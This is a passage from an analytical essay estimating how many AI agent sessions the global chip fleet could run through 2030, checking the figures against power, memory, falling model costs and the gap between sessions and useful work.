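| Frontier models of 2026 | Typical agent use | Typical | 1–5 | 70–330 million | 150–750 million | 0.3–1.5 billion |

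Real use would be far below these ceilings. About 10% to 50% of the fleet would be working for customers at an average moment in 2030 if 30% to 70% of chips serve customers, 50% to 80% of those are busy, and some of the newest chips are still waiting to be installed. A quarter of the middle fleet estimate is 37.5 million GB300 equivalents, which could run 2.2 billion DeepSeek sessions, 750 million long Kimi sessions with reused caches, or 40 million to 190 million frontier sessions.

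Power gives a rough check on the table. The middle fleet needs about 220 GW of data centre capacity. At today's efficiency of 21,000 to 25,000 agents per megawatt, that would run 4.6 to 5.5 billion DeepSeek agents, compared with 8.6 billion in the table. To reach the table's figure, chips would have to run about 1.7 times as many agents per watt as the GB300, which is plausible for the generations that will make up most of the 2030 fleet. The 94 GW that the IEA projects would support only about 2 billion agents at today's efficiency.

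The row for fast sessions is an upper limit, because it assumes that the chips generate the same total number of tokens whether each session runs at 180 tokens per second or 35. In practice, total output falls as sessions get faster. In the MLCommons tests that Nexithon Technologies describes, serving five requests at once instead of 1,536 made each one about five times as fast but cut total output by a factor of 61.

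Memory could also lower the counts for long sessions. Rubin has 36 GB of memory per H100e, so Rubin chips equivalent to one GB300 would hold about 108 GB. That is enough for at most 24 caches of 128,000 tokens, barely more than the 20 in the table, or three caches of a million tokens.

### Does a shortage of chips keep the numbers low?

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) argues that the world doesn't have enough chips for a large population of AI agents working 40 hours a week without supervision. A chatbot spends most of its time waiting for the user's next request, while an independent agent keeps working, so today's hardware can support fewer agents than most people would guess. The article predicts that the number will grow quickly.

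The argument is right about the largest models in their first months. A company with a tenth of the 50 million H100e that designers will have sold by the end of 2026 would have the equivalent of 2 million GB300s. If it used 27% of them to serve customers and two-thirds of those were busy, an average of about 360,000 chips would be serving customers at any moment. At one to five sessions per chip, they could run 360,000 to 1.8 million copies of its best model. With many millions of customers, the company would have to ration that model, as Anthropic did in spring 2026. Running the copies at many times human speed would reduce the number further.

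So few copies would not necessarily make AI safe, because the company could run several times as many by switching chips from research. Even a million copies of a capable hacker or researcher would outnumber the people in most professions.

The scarcity is also unlikely to last. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Li found that the fleet's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Even under the low estimate for 2030, the fleet would run 17 million agents at once if a quarter of its chips were busy and each busy chip ran one frontier session. Working around the clock, those agents could supply as many hours as 70 million full-time employees.

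That calculation assumes that the models will need as much hardware in 2030 as the best ones do now, but developers keep matching the abilities of older models with cheaper ones. According to Stewart, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 47% per quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Using 21,024 price observations and benchmark scores, he estimated that the price of AI of a given quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those that had probably leaked into training data, the rate changed by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds the size of the whole measured decline.

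Zhu's slower rate still changes the count for 2030. Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which the fleet forecast already includes. If hardware costs fall 30% a year and prices halve, models would need about 30% less hardware each year for the same ability. After four years, a chip could run more than four times as many sessions at the level of today's frontier, or 4 to 22 sessions per GB300. A quarter of the middle fleet would then run about 170 million to 830 million sessions. Extending the 13-fold rate for four years would give hundreds of billions, but there is no reason to expect that pace to last so long.

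A shortage of computing capacity could therefore limit how many copies of the newest and largest models run at once, while older abilities become abundant. If a dangerous ability first appeared in an expensive model, people would have some time to respond before millions of users could run it. They would have less time than the hardware limits alone suggest, because cheaper models would also have that ability within a few years.

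### Why sessions don't measure useful work

Two agents that run for the same hour can accomplish very different amounts of work. An agent that waits for a slow program or repeats a failed attempt still counts as a session. Researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London are measuring part of this difference. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates the time agents spend running the model from the time they spend waiting for tools, on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Tenstorrent.

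Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem either. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read.

The number of tokens needed for a job has also risen. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased token use faster than the price per token fell. If this continues, longer jobs could partly offset improvements that let a chip run more sessions.

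Comparisons with human workers can also underestimate what AI agents could do. Dean treats 10 words per second as human thinking speed. An agent writing 35 tokens per second produces about 26 words, so it thinks about 2.6 times as fast by that measure. If it spends half its time waiting for tools and half its attempts fail, it would do about 65% as much per hour as a person who never failed. Working 4.2 times as many hours, it would match nearly three such employees. If nine in ten attempts failed, it would match about half of one, and people would have to find and correct its mistakes.

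Some jobs also benefit much more from extra copies than others. Thousands of agents can search different programs for security flaws without getting in each other's way. Research is harder to divide because many ideas need experiments, which need chips. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, reasoning that more researchers would mostly be waiting for results.
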